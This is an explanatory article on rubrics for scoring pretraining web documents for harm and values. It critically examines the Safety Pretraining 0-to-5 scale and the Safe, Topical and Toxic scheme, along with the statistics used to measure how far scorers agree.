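# Rubrics for scoring web documents on values, ethics and depictions of AI

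## What a document rubric is and how to judge one

A document rubric is a set of written criteria for giving a document a label or a score. Schoolteachers mark essays with rubrics, and social scientists use them, usually called codebooks, to sort newspaper articles. Developers of large language models now apply rubrics to the pretraining corpus, the far larger collection of documents, mostly web pages, from which a model first learns to predict text. Many of these rubrics rate general quality or usefulness in a classroom. Others assess how a page treats a dangerous subject, what moral claims it makes, whether it argues honestly, or how it portrays artificial intelligence. The labels and numbers produced by this second group are value scores. The scorer, which applies the rubric, can be a person (an annotator), a large model with the rubric in its prompt, or a small classifier trained to imitate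 either.

### What developers do with the scores

Modern corpora are too large for anyone to read in full. FineWeb, the open collection of web text that Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) document in *The FineWeb Datasets*, contains 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Older filters relied on rules that a program can check mechanically. The filter for C4, an earlier corpus, discarded every page that contained a word from a list of bad words. Such rules are transparent and take little compute, but they capture only the surface of a document, as Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Data Strategies for Large Language Models*. A rubric is an attempt to capture differences that a word list can't, such as the difference between a page that uses a slur to insult people and a page about the slur's history.

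The crudest use of a score is to remove pages. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) use a single safety score to filter pages, to have a model rewrite unsafe pages in an explanatory tone, and to insert a warning marker into unsafe text so that the model being trained learns to tell it apart. They intervene this early because, they argue, unsafe patterns learned in pretraining are hard to remove later.

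Developers can also change how often a page turns up in training. *Gaperon* (2025), which presents a suite of English and French models, uses quality scores both to filter documents and to weight sampling. Raising the weight of one kind of document is called upsampling. The survey by Xu and colleagues relates removal and weighting through $q_i$, the probability that training draws document $i$. Removal sets $q_i = 0$ for every rejected page and $q_i = 1/|S|$ for every page in the retained set $S$. Weighting allows any values of $q_i$ that sum to one, so removal is the special case in which each page gets either zero or an equal share. With weighting, a page with a doubtful score can stay in the corpus and come up less often, so a scoring error does less harm.

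### From the rubric to the threshold

In an invented example, a museum publishes an account of a massacre on its website, and a web crawler copies the page into a corpus that a developer wants to score for harm.

The developer writes the rubric and puts it into a prompt. A large model then applies it to only a sample of the documents, because scoring all of them would cost too much. *LittleLearner* (2026), a project that restricts a model's training text to primary-school material, estimates that labelling all of FineWeb-Edu (the educational subset of FineWeb) would cost about 46 million US dollars with Gemini Flash, one of Google's cheaper models. Samples run to a few hundred thousand pages. For the Hindi model in *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), for example, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 320,000 documents.

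Next, in a step called distillation, the developer trains a small classifier that needs little compute to reproduce the large model's labels, and runs it over the whole corpus. The *Gaperon* team trained theirs on 500,000 labelled documents and scored an English corpus of 6.5 billion documents in roughly 2,800 GPU-hours. Finally, the developer picks a threshold and acts on the pages that fall on the wrong side of it. *PROPELLA-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) calls this sequence the dominant way of filtering for quality with models since FineWeb-Edu popularised it in 2024.

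The museum's page is almost certainly not in the sample, because in a corpus like Gaperon's the large model labels fewer than one document in 10,000. The page instead gets its score from the small classifier, which doesn't take the rubric as input and has only learned which features of a text went with which labels. The large model can misapply the rubric, and the classifier can then mispredict the label the large model would have given. The second error is presumably worst for unusual pages, because the sample has few of them.

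### The choices inside a rubric

Suppose that the museum's page has four passages, and that the harm rubric has six levels: 0 for no violence, 1 for a mention of it, 2 for a description of deaths or injuries, 3 for usable detail about weapons or methods, 4 for hateful language, and 5 for a call to violence. A scorer who saw each passage alone would give these levels:

| Passage | Level |
|---|---|
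| Opening hours and directions | 0 |
| Narrative of the day, with a survivor's testimony | 2 |
| The commander's written order to kill the villagers, reproduced in full | 5 |
| Curator's note on the trial that followed | 1 |

A page's overall score depends on how the rubric combines its criteria. Maini and colleagues instruct the scorer to start from 0 and assign the highest level that applies, without summing. Under that rule the museum's page gets a 5 because of one quoted document. The FineWeb-Edu prompt instead adds a point for each criterion the page meets, which Penedo and colleagues preferred because the model can then build the score step by step. If each of the five harmful features were worth one point, the museum's page would score 3, because it mentions violence, describes deaths and contains a call to kill. The highest-level rule suits properties where one bad sentence is enough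 to condemn a page, while adding points suits properties made of several parts. For harmful content, adding points can give a page with several mild features a higher score than a short, plain incitement.

Small classifiers often take only a few hundred tokens at a time, so developers cut longer pages into chunks and must decide how to combine the chunk scores. *Edu-QuRating* (2026), a study of educational filtering, averages the scores of 512-token chunks. Maini and colleagues take the maximum over chunks for their small classifiers. The museum's page has an average score of 2 and a maximum of 5, so if the developer drops everything at level 4 or above, the page is kept under the average and deleted under the maximum. A scorer that reads the whole page at once can interpret the order in light of the curator's note, which neither formula can do.

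Whether the note should count depends on whether the rubric scores a page's topic or its treatment of that topic. A topic rubric flags the museum's page because it is about mass killing, while a treatment rubric takes into account that the museum explains and condemns the killing. Many prompts fall between the two. The prompt in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), which scores web documents before they go into fine-tuning experiments on harmful model behaviour, instructs the scorer to judge "regardless of tone or theme". Yet its misalignment score measures whether the document contains harmful or coercive content, and the museum's page quotes some.

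A rubric can sort documents into unordered categories or place them on an ordered scale. Unordered categories ("remembrance", "news", "incitement") let the developer write a separate rule for each, but the developer can't average them or set an adjustable threshold. An ordered scale allows both, but it ranks unlike things together, so a detailed weapon description and a racist joke may land one step apart for no good reason. Severity scales also run in only one direction, from harmless to severe. *VALUEFLOW* (2026), a framework for steering models by values, rates texts from −10 (strongly opposes a given value) through 0 (neutral) to +10 (strongly supports it). With tolerance as the value, the museum's page might get +7 and a page that celebrates the massacre −9, while a severity scale could easily give both the same score.

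The remaining decision is how many properties to score. The museum's page would do well on usefulness for teaching history but perhaps badly on harm, and a single overall score doesn't show how the two were weighed. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* keeps an educational score and a toxicity score separate. Idahl and colleagues score 18 properties, which a developer can use to build a filter. In *Introspective X Training* (2026), a method that trains models on documents together with written feedback about them, the scorer rates five dimensions and then adds an overall score with no stated formula, so the weighting of the five is left to the scoring model.

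Adding properties to a rubric helps only if they measure different things. *Edu-QuRating* keeps a document only if it scores above the median on factual accuracy, lesson engagement and pedagogical structure. This rule would keep 12.5% of documents if the three scores were independent and 50% if they were identical. It kept 16.12% of 322 million documents, so the scores overlap rather little.

### How far scorers agree

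A developer who has settled these choices still needs to know whether the scores are reliable and have construct validity. Reliability is how closely repeated or independent scores of the same document agree. Construct validity is how well the score measures the property it is named after.

Reliability is easier to quantify than validity. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) focuses on test–retest reliability, the stability of a measurement over time. Its example of poor reliability is a respected New York teacher whom a statistical model of teaching quality rated 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. For a rubric, agreement between different scorers matters just as much, since criteria are written down so that other people can apply them.

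The obvious measure, the share of documents on which two scorers agree, misleads when the property is rare. Let two scorers each read 1,000 pages and flag 50 of them as harmful, with 25 pages flagged by both. Each has then flagged 25 pages that the other passed, and both have passed the remaining 925. They agree on 950 pages, or 95%. Cohen's kappa corrects this for luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

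Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each scorer flagged the same number of pages at random. Two such scorers would both flag a page with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 and both pass it with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so $p_e$ = 0.905. Kappa is then (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.045 / 0.095, or about 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

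The correction matters here because a scorer that passed all 1,000 pages unread would also agree with either colleague 95% of the time, but its kappa would be 0. If the two scorers had each flagged 500 pages and still disagreed on 50, kappa would be 0.90. So a kappa from a balanced test set doesn't carry over to the open web, where harmful pages are scarce (Maini and colleagues note that most pretraining documents sit at 0 on their scale).

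A few other statistics recur in work on rubrics:

- Weighted kappa counts near misses as partial agreement. With quadratic weights, confusing a 0 with a 5 costs 25 times as much as confusing a 0 with a 1.
- Krippendorff's alpha extends the chance correction to any number of scorers, to several kinds of scale and to data with gaps.
- Precision is the share of flagged documents that deserve the flag according to the reference labels, the labels against which a developer tests a scorer.
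- Recall is the share of documents deserving a flag that the scorer catches.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R), and is high only when both are.

If we treat the first scorer's labels in the example as the reference, the second scorer has 50% precision, 50% recall and an F1 of 0.5. These figures describe its performance on harmful pages much better than 95% does.

Raising a filter's precision usually lowers its recall, so developers favor one or the other depending on their purpose. The filter in *LittleLearner* favors precision. On two sets of graded reading material, it admits almost nothing above primary-school level but rejects 58% to 65% of the suitable texts. Maini and colleagues want high recall on unsafe pages, so they run two scorers and keep the harsher score. The second policy is riskier for the museum, because its page will be marked unsafe if either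 scorer objects to the commander's order.

### Why agreement is not enough

All of these figures compare one set of labels with another. The reference labels usually come from a large model, so a high F1 shows that the small classifier imitates that model well, but doesn't show whether the model was right. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with a measure that hasn't been properly validated can produce "a false sense of security". Using human labels doesn't solve this problem by itself. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) reviews the use of language models as judges and finds that the human judgements behind common benchmarks often rest on vague or missing definitions. It also reports that research on such judges has examined consistency far more than validity.

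A simple error model shows why consistency can't stand in for validity. Write the $n$-th score of a document as

$$x_n = v + b + \epsilon_n$$

where $v$ is the true value, $\epsilon_n$ is random error that differs from one scoring to the next, and $b$ is a systematic error that stays put. Reliability is about $\epsilon_n$. A developer can shrink its effect by averaging many scorings. The average then settles on $v + b$, and no amount of repetition reveals $b$. Worse, $b$ can differ between groups of documents. Jacobs and Wallach give the homely case of heights on dating sites, where men and women both exaggerate but men exaggerate more, so that even a million profiles would give the wrong difference between them.

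A fixed document classifier gives the same text the same score every time, so it has effectively no random error, but its scores can still partly measure style. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026), Xu and colleagues rephrased web documents in the style of Wikipedia and ran several educational classifiers on both versions. Every classifier scored the Wikipedia-style versions higher. Even with the FineWeb-Edu classifier, which was the least affected, the rewording reversed the decision for about 7% of documents. Scores from large prompted models have the same problem. The *Introspective X Training* team acknowledges that its rubric probably conflates conventionality with quality, since conventional boilerplate code got high marks.

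Validity has no single formula, unlike kappa. Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree and expect developers to support it with several kinds of evidence. Reliability still comes first in practice, because a score that varies across ratings of the same document is hard to check against anything.

It also helps to know whether reliability or validity has failed. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022), on measures of bias in language technology, notes that an unreliable measure may be a poor implementation of a sound idea, while an invalid one may measure some other property well. If two scorers give the museum's page a 2 and a 5, the rubric probably lacks a sentence on whether quoted orders count, and the developer can add it. If every scorer gives it a 5, they agree perfectly and the rubric may detect violent language fairly well, but a developer who deletes the page for promoting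 violence has misread the score.

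## The 0-to-5 safety scale of Safety Pretraining

The safety score in *Safety Pretraining* comes from a prompt that Maini and colleagues print in full. The scorer has to judge how appropriate a text is for the public, for schools and for general audiences, and place it on a scale from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). The prompt describes each level under several headings, condensed here:

| Level | Language | Advice | Themes and references |
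|---|---|---|---|
| 0 Safe | Respectful | | No adult themes, violence or illegal activities |
| 1 Minimally unsafe | Mild profanity, slang | | Alcohol, mild romance, stressful topics |
| 2 Slightly unsafe | Minor insults, sarcasm | Mild financial, legal or medical advice without a professional's endorsement or a disclaimer | Brief, indirect mentions of politics, religion or controversy |
| 3 Moderately unsafe | Stereotypes and insults against social groups, without aggressive intent | | Non-graphic sex, moderate violence, brief mentions of weapons, self-harm or crime |
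| 4 Clearly unsafe | Strong profanity, slurs | Detailed advice that could lead to harm | Extremism, conspiracy theories, detailed references to illegal activities, encouragement of self-harm or violence |
| 5 Highly unsafe | Hate speech, threats, calls to action against people or groups | Promotion of illegal or harmful actions, or instructions for them | Graphic adult content involving illegal activities, personal information disclosed without consent |

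### What the levels measure

Each level also has a line on suitability. A level-0 text suits children, a level-3 text may need parental guidance, and public platforms should restrict or remove a level-4 text. In this respect the scale resembles a film rating, particularly at level 1, which includes a forum post with a "damn" in it and a short story in which two people drink wine on a date.

Level 2 also includes content that wouldn't concern a film board. A retired teacher's blog post recommending index funds gets a 2 if it has no disclaimer. Read literally, the scale also gives a 2 to a recipe that the cook says she makes for Ramadan, because a passing mention of religious belief is enough. Only brief and indirect mentions count, so a long article on Lutheran doctrine matches no criterion at any level, and the scorer has to guess whether more religion means a higher score or a 0.

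A brief mention of crime gets a 3 and a detailed one gets a 4, so a careful account of a burglary trial scores higher than a one-line report of the burglary. Level 5 includes personal information published without consent, but a scorer who has only the text can't tell whether anyone consented. Levels 4 and 5 also seem to overlap, since encouraging dangerous actions is a 4, promoting harmful actions is a 5, and it's hard to see how a document could do one without the other.

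The score combines at least five properties: how rude a text is, whether it suits children, whether its advice has professional backing, what it is about, and whether it urges anyone to do harm. Because the scorer assigns the highest level that applies, a 4 can come from any of them. A page with that score may contain heavy swearing, report a fraud trial in detail or encourage readers to hurt themselves, and a developer would probably not want to treat these pages alike. The scorer also returns a short reason with each score, such as "hate speech" or "financial advice", which could help to tell them apart, but Maini and colleagues use only the number to decide what happens to a page.

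### Two test cases

Safety Pretraining uses a factual page about lynching as an example of rewriting, but prints it without a score. The page comes from an online picture collection and consists of a postcard's caption and some website boilerplate. The caption places the lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, in 1920, describes two Black victims still hanging and a third on the ground, and notes that such postcards were popular souvenirs.

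This page gets a 3 or a 4 under the rubric. It mentions a crime briefly, which is a 3. It is unclear whether it also depicts "moderate violence", since lynching is severe violence, and the rubric has no line for severe violence that a page only reports. The closest line covers detailed references to illegal activities, at level 4, so the score depends on whether a sentence about the position of the bodies counts as detail. An encyclopedia article that named the victims and reconstructed the night would clearly get a 4, so it could score worse than the bare caption because it tells the reader more. A white supremacist's page with the same photograph would get a 5 for hate speech, only one level above the encyclopedia article.

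The prompt asks the scorer to understand context and tone, yet no level makes an allowance for a historical or educational purpose. (The Safe, Topical and Toxic scheme, by contrast, scores intent and has a separate label for pages that discuss harm without promoting it.)

The prompt ends with a worked example that gives a 4 to a sentence whose speaker wants to overthrow the government because its members are all corrupt and don't care about the people. The justification says that the sentence promotes extremist beliefs and advocates an illegal act. But promoting illegal actions is a criterion for level 5, as is a call to action against a group, so under the highest-level rule the sentence should get a 5, even by the prompt's own justification. The error matters because the scoring model receives this example with every page it scores.

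The reading is also debatable. The sentence mentions no violence, and people have brought down governments with strikes and street protests. Overthrowing the government is presumably illegal nearly everywhere, but a rubric that equates illegality with harm gives a 4 to both a militia leader in a democracy and a dissident under a junta.

### Building the scorers

Safety Pretraining used GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model, to score a sample of FineWeb with the prompt. Scoring the whole corpus required a cheaper model, so the team tried five open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, refining the setup on 128 random FineWeb pages. 128 pages is a small sample given how rare high scores are. GPT-4o-mini gave a 4 or a 5 to 71 of the 3,001 pages in the team's held-out test set, so a random 128 would contain about three such pages.

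The scorer must return its score and reason in JSON, a format that programs can parse, but about 25% of the answers from Meta's LLaMA models were malformed. The team fixed this by starting each answer with the opening of the JSON object, which the model then only had to continue. This prevents the model from reasoning before it starts the object. The template also puts the score before the reason, so a model that follows it gives a score first and justifies it afterward.

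Once the format worked, the LLaMA models often gave a 4 or a 5 to pages that both GPT-4o-mini and human reviewers had scored 0. In one of Maini and colleagues' examples, the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model gave a 4 to an article about a student's home-made robotic sunglasses, which lower a shade in bright light. The article opens with a joke about the sun as a glowing ball that sends radiation at everyone, and the model's stated reason for the score was that the text suggested self-harm and radiation exposure. A smaller LLaMA model gave a 3 to a page on climate forecasts for a Canadian valley, citing financial advice and harmful activity. Qwen 2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, gave a 3 to a page of Christmas worksheets for kindergarten, citing illegal activity.

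These are mainly failures of small models, since GPT-4o judged all three pages safe. But the rubric probably contributes, because it lists dozens of ways for a page to be unsafe and, under the highest-level rule, a single match is enough to raise the score. A model prone to spurious matches will therefore nearly always err toward a higher score.

Safety Pretraining pairs the larger Qwen 2.5-7B with a small classifier built on gte-base, a 137-million-parameter text-embedding model. Since most web pages score 0, the classifier's training data combined 30,000 FineWeb pages with 9,000 toxic texts from the message board 4chan and two toxicity datasets, and errors on unsafe pages carried extra weight. A page's final score is the higher of the two models' scores. The table gives recall against GPT-4o-mini's labels, first counting pages at level 1 or above as unsafe, then only those at level 3 or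 above. It also gives the F1 averaged over the six levels.

| Scorer | Recall, level 1 and up | Recall, level 3 and up | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity checker | 3% | 9% | |
| Llama Guard | 10% | 26% | |
| Small classifier (gte-base) | 77% | 68% | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 89% | 52% | 0.35 |
| Higher of the two | 95% | 75% | 0.36 |

The profanity checker and Llama Guard, Meta's filter for harmful chatbot conversations, may still work well for their intended purposes despite their low figures here. When pages at level 1 or above count as unsafe, they can include a page about wine, which Meta didn't design Llama Guard to catch.

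It is also unclear where the labels came from. The abstract and introduction of the April 2025 version say that GPT-4 produced 10,000 labels. The methods section mentions 10,000 examples labelled by experts and, a paragraph later, scores from GPT-4o-mini. The appendix lists the 39,000 training texts. The abstract that Maini and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference does not say who or what produced the labels. Expert labels would tie the classifier to human judgement, but the test labels come from GPT-4o-mini, so a recall of 95% means that the combined scorer catches 95% of what GPT-4o-mini flags. The paper mentions human reviewers only in its remark about the LLaMA models' high scores, and it does not report how often the reviewers agreed with GPT-4o-mini.

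Taking the higher of the two scores improves recall but keeps every false alarm from either scorer. GPT-4o-mini gave 2,548 of the test pages a score of 0. Qwen flagged 621 of these and the small classifier flagged 191, so the combined score flags at least 621, or 24%. At least 59% of all the pages it flags are safe according to the reference labels.

Errors at the top of the scale do more damage. The small classifier alone gave 107 test pages a 4 or 5. GPT-4o-mini had given 50 of those pages a 4 or 5 and 20 of them a 0. The combined score's accuracy at these levels is unclear because the published breakdown doesn't fit the stated rule. The breakdown shows 71 safe pages at level 4 or 5, but the two scorers together put at most 29 there.

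*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reported a similar result from an audit of a safety classifier with a 0-to-5 scale. Of 975 documents that the classifier had rated severe, re-annotation confirmed the rating for 2.7% and found 61% benign. Typical false alarms were source code, safety data sheets and domain ownership records. Like Maini and colleagues, the team accepted false alarms to miss fewer harmful pages. A false alarm in its pipeline only adds an unnecessary reflection to a harmless text, whereas in *Safety Pretraining* it can change the text itself.

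### What each score set off

Pages scored 0 went into training unchanged. LLaMA 3.1-8B rewrote pages scored 1 to 3 in a randomly chosen format, such as a podcast, a textbook chapter, a teacher's script, a conversation between friends or a children's video. Nearly all the prompts specify middle-school students as the audience. They typically require the model to keep the central ideas, explain why each sensitive idea is sensitive, and make every sentence safe out of context. Early prompts produced texts so sanitized that they often skipped critical details, and asking for a teacher's script worked best.

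For the postcard page, the model wrote a conversation in which a child asks a parent about an old picture of people hanging from trees. The parent answers that some people did very hurtful things to others, called lynchings, which had to do with racism. The published part of the rewrite omits Duluth, 1920, the number of victims and the souvenir trade, and adds trees, which the caption doesn't mention. A reader who had never heard of lynching would learn more from it than from the original page about why lynching was wrong, but less about what happened.

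Pages at levels 4 and 5 lose more of their original content. Safety Pretraining used a model to turn each one into a dialogue in which a user makes a request based on the page's problematic elements and an assistant politely refuses, explains why and, where appropriate, suggests an alternative. LLaMA 3.1-8B then turned such dialogues into web articles with a moral lesson. If the postcard page gets a 4 instead of a 3, the training data gets a refusal instead of a history lesson. If a harmless page gets a 4, the model presumably has to invent a harmful request.

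A program inserts the harmfulness tag at random into raw text that the scorers found unsafe, before about one word in twenty. During generation, a search procedure keeps several candidate continuations, drops the half most likely to be followed by the tag, and continues with the most probable of the rest.

### Why the safety gains don't validate the scale

The headline result is a fall in attack success from 38.8% to 8.4%. Attack success is the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer. Maini and colleagues measured it on models with 1.7 billion parameters at three stages:

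| Stage | Ordinary pretraining | Safety pretraining | Safety pretraining plus marker-guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 44.1% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| After safety tuning | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| After further training on math problems | 38.8% | 23.0% | 8.3% |

Right after safety tuning, the ordinary model does almost as well as the others. The headline figures come from the last row (where 8.3% in the chart is 8.4% in the abstract), measured after the team had trained the models further on GSM8K, a set of harmless math word problems. This extra training undid most of the ordinary model's safety tuning. General ability was almost the same with raw data, which averaged 42.8% over nine benchmarks, as with all the new texts, which averaged 42.9%.

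The ablations, experiments that add one component at a time, use the same last stage. Training on raw data gave 38.8%, and training only on level-0 pages gave 43.8%, which is worse. Adding the rewritten pages brought attack success down to 33.6%, the refusal dialogues to 25.1% and the moral texts to 23.0%. Maini and colleagues credit the moral texts with the largest gain, but a drop of 2.1 points is the smallest of the three. (In the running text the final figure is 20.0%, which would make the drop 5.1 points, still the smallest.)

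None of these comparisons varies the rubric. To test the scale, one would run the same pipeline with scores from a different rubric, or with randomly chosen pages in place of the flagged ones, and check whether attack success rises. The refusal dialogues closely resemble the safety tests, in which a model should turn down a harmful request, so they might help just as much if the requests came from a list of harm categories instead of scored web pages.

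Only the model trained on level-0 pages isolates the effect of the score, and it was less safe than the model trained without filtering. Maini and colleagues attribute this to the model never having seen unsafe patterns and so not learning how to respond to them. If they are right, the result isn't evidence against the scores either. Part of the 5-point rise may also be noise, since the paper gives only one figure per condition.

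The best evidence for the scores comes from the marker. Before any tuning, marker-guided search cut attack success from 28.8% to 11.6%. The model had learned the marker only from pretraining, where the scores determined which texts received it, so the scores must carry some information about harm. But because the marker has no levels, its success supports only a rough division of the web into safe and unsafe text. It doesn't show whether a 2 is worse than a 1, or whether an encyclopedia article on lynching belongs at the same level as a page of slurs. The later study *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) uses the same interventions and varies only when they begin (after 0%, 20% or 60% of 600 billion training tokens), so it doesn't test the scale either.

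## Separating discussion of harm from promotion of it: the Safe, Topical and Toxic scheme

The 0-to-5 safety scale has no level for a page that discusses a harm without promoting it. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) give such pages their own label, Topical, alongside Safe and Toxic. Safe pages are unrelated to any harm on a fixed list. Topical pages discuss one of the harms, for instance as news, analysis or prevention. Toxic pages promote a harm or teach readers how to commit it. A developer can delete the Toxic pages and keep the Topical ones, which Mendu and colleagues consider essential to a model's competence.

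Each page gets a label in each of five categories, so it can be Topical for hate and Toxic for illegal activities. The definitions, condensed, are as follows:

| Category | Topical | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | Neutral records of extremist activity, criticism of violent ideologies | Racial hatred, endorsement of terrorism, harassment campaigns |
| Ideological harm | Analysis of conspiracy theories, reporting on misinformation | Health disinformation, political radicalization, pseudoscience |
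| Sexual content | Clinical sexual health resources, artistic nudity | Sexual exploitation, normalization of non-consensual acts |
| Illegal activities | Debates on drug policy, ethical hacking tutorials | Guides to financial fraud, promotion of darknet markets |
| Self-inflicted harm | Recovery programs, clinical guidelines on eating disorders | Romanticized suicide, pro-anorexia communities, instructions for substance abuse |

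### Where the line runs

A charity's page on suicide prevention might list warning signs, advise readers to ask a worried friend directly about suicide, and give a helpline number. A keyword filter would probably discard the page because the word "suicide" appears in nearly every paragraph, but the scheme classes it as Topical. A blog post that presents a musician's suicide as a beautiful and fitting end to his life is Toxic because it makes suicide attractive, even if it uses the word only once and contains no practical information.

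The museum's page about a massacre and an encyclopedia article on the Duluth lynchings would also be Topical for hate and violence. A white supremacist's page with the article's photograph would be Toxic. The 0-to-5 scale puts the article and the white supremacist's page one level apart, whereas under this scheme a developer keeps the article and deletes the white supremacist's page.

Mendu and colleagues describe the labels as a matter of intent, but some of their examples don't fit that description well. In practice, the labels seem to depend on both the writer's intent and what a reader might do. Their Toxic example for self-inflicted harm is a page from a soundproofing website on how to vomit quietly. Its author may have been writing for people with a stomach bug, but a reader with bulimia could misuse the advice. Ethical hacking tutorials are labeled Topical, even though a criminal could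 learn from them.

Other pages don't clearly fit one label. Someone who describes their own suicidal thoughts on a forum is neither promoting suicide nor analyzing it. Mendu and colleagues name suicidal ideation as one of the main subjects of Toxic pages about self-harm, which suggests that some of these posts are labeled Toxic. The distinction between Safe and Topical is also unclear, because the paper defines Safe pages as unrelated to the harms in one place and as "educational" in another. This hardly matters to a developer who keeps both Safe and Topical pages.

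### The test pages

To test the scheme, Mendu and colleagues drew 1 million random pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Few random pages touch on any of the harms, so the team first filtered them using OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a prompt meant to catch every page even remotely connected to a harm. This left about 50,000 candidates. The team then sampled across topics and added some unrelated pages for variety, ending up with 491 pages.

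Two in-house experts, each with more than five years of experience with such content, labelled every page independently. They then discussed their disagreements and refined the guidelines. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.77, which is respectable for labels that depend on guessing a writer's intent. But it was calculated for the whole set, so we can't tell from it whether the experts agreed as well about hatred as about pornography.

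Using GPT-4 Omni to pick the candidates probably makes the test easier. The team checked the broad prompt on about 200 pages found through search engines, and the prompt caught all of them. But pages that turn up in a search for a harmful topic are likely to be obvious. A page that spreads hatred in coded language might escape both the search and the prompt, and so never reach the experts. The recall figures therefore mostly describe toxic pages that the same model had already flagged.

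### Results by category and the reporting page

The prompt that assigns the final labels is the Topical and Toxic Prompt, or TTP. It combines guidelines with worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. This is how its Toxic labels compare with those of the experts when GPT-4 Omni applies it:

| Category | Toxic pages in the test set | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 43 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
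| Ideological harm | 50 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Sexual content | 41 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Illegal activities | 21 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Self-inflicted harm | 12 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Toxic in any category | | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

The figure for all categories together is higher than the figures for four of the five individual categories. This is possible because a page counts as correct in the last row if the experts and the prompt both label it Toxic, even for different reasons. If the experts label a page Toxic for hatred and the prompt labels it Toxic for disinformation, the page is an error in both categories but correct in the last row. The last row is the relevant one for a developer who only wants to delete Toxic pages, while the other rows are useful to anyone who wants to treat hatred differently from disinformation.

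Precision is lowest for self-inflicted harm, the category that includes the suicide-prevention page Mendu and colleagues use to motivate the scheme. The prompt caught 10 of the 12 Toxic pages (recall 0.83), but it also flagged about 7 pages that the experts hadn't called Toxic (precision 0.59). The sample is too small to support firm conclusions, but the result isn't reassuring.

For hate and violence, Mendu and colleagues blame scoring errors on what they call reporting pages. These pages describe a hateful or violent incident, often quoting the hateful words, without justifying or promoting them. For example, a local newspaper might print the threats that a man shouted at a family on a bus. A scorer has to attribute those threats to the man rather than the newspaper. The difficulty of doing this explains false alarms. It may also explain some of the misses, if hateful writers present their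 material as news and the prompt classifies it as reporting.

Philosophers call this the distinction between using words and mentioning them. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) examines the same problem in replies to hate speech. It cites research from 2018 that had already identified mentions of toxic phrases as a source of false alarms, with examples such as a moderator's note that quotes the insulting comment she has just deleted. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) cites audits that found commercial moderation systems still systematically flagging counter-speech and reclaimed slurs.

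Across all the categories, Mendu and colleagues publish precision and recall only for the Toxic label, so it is unknown how well the prompt tells Topical pages from Safe ones. They also improved the prompt by repeatedly checking it against these 491 pages, so the F1 of 0.83 is probably somewhat higher than it would be on new pages. The paper mentions a held-out development set as well, but doesn't explain how the two sets relate.

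### The same prompt on other models

Mendu and colleagues ran the same prompt on three other models: Google's Gemini 2 Flash and Gemma 2 27B, and R1-LLaMa 32B, a smaller relative of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. They also tested Perspective API, a widely used toxicity scorer that doesn't take a prompt.

| Scorer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTP on GPT-4 Omni | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
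| TTP on Gemini 2 Flash | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| TTP on Gemma 2 27B | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| TTP on R1-LLaMa 32B | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Perspective API | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.63 |

When run on Gemini 2 Flash, the carefully tuned prompt does no better than Perspective API, and when run on Gemma it does much worse. The team had to split the text into 500-character pieces for Perspective API.

Most of the loss is in recall. When Gemma flags a page, the experts agree about 7 times in 10, but it misses 77% of the pages they called Toxic, compared with 21% for GPT-4 Omni. Given the same instructions, Gemma is much more lenient about what counts as promoting harm rather than discussing it. A developer who ran the published prompt on Gemma and checked only the flagged pages might conclude that it was working.

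R1-LLaMa 32B scored so low that something else may have gone wrong. Its recall of 0.03 means that it caught about 5 toxic pages, and its precision of 0.50 means that it flagged only about 10 pages in all. It may have classified nearly everything as acceptable, but many of its answers may also have been malformed, as the LLaMA models' answers often were for Maini and colleagues. Mendu and colleagues don't break the errors down.

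They attribute the gap to having tuned the prompt on GPT-4 Omni. That is plausible, but the experiment can't show whether a model scored poorly because the prompt transferred badly or because the model is bad at the task. Tuning a separate prompt for each model and measuring the remaining gap would help distinguish the two. The comparison also favors GPT-4 Omni because that model selected most of the test pages.

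Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested prompts optimized for one model on another, using a benchmark of logical inference between sentences, and accuracy fell by only 1.4% on average. This is consistent with the table because the baselines differ. *Surrogate Fidelity* compares each model with its own earlier performance, so a transferred prompt can do no harm even if the model performs worse than the one the prompt was optimized for.

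In *Large Language Models for Oral History Understanding* (2025), prompts designed with ChatGPT worked almost as well on Llama and Qwen for judging whether a passage was positive or negative. They transferred noticeably worse for sorting passages by meaning, which the study attributes to the finer boundaries between categories. The boundary between Topical and Toxic is also very fine. *xList-Hate* (2026) cites earlier work showing that models often disagree markedly when judging the same text for hate speech.

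The figure of 0.83 therefore applies to the prompt and GPT-4 Omni together, and a developer who uses the prompt with another model has to run the human test again. Developers sometimes have to switch because OpenAI retires its models, which then stop accepting requests. According to a reply to Patel (2026) on Microsoft's support forum, standard deployments of GPT-4 Omni on the company's cloud service were due to end on 31 March 2026.

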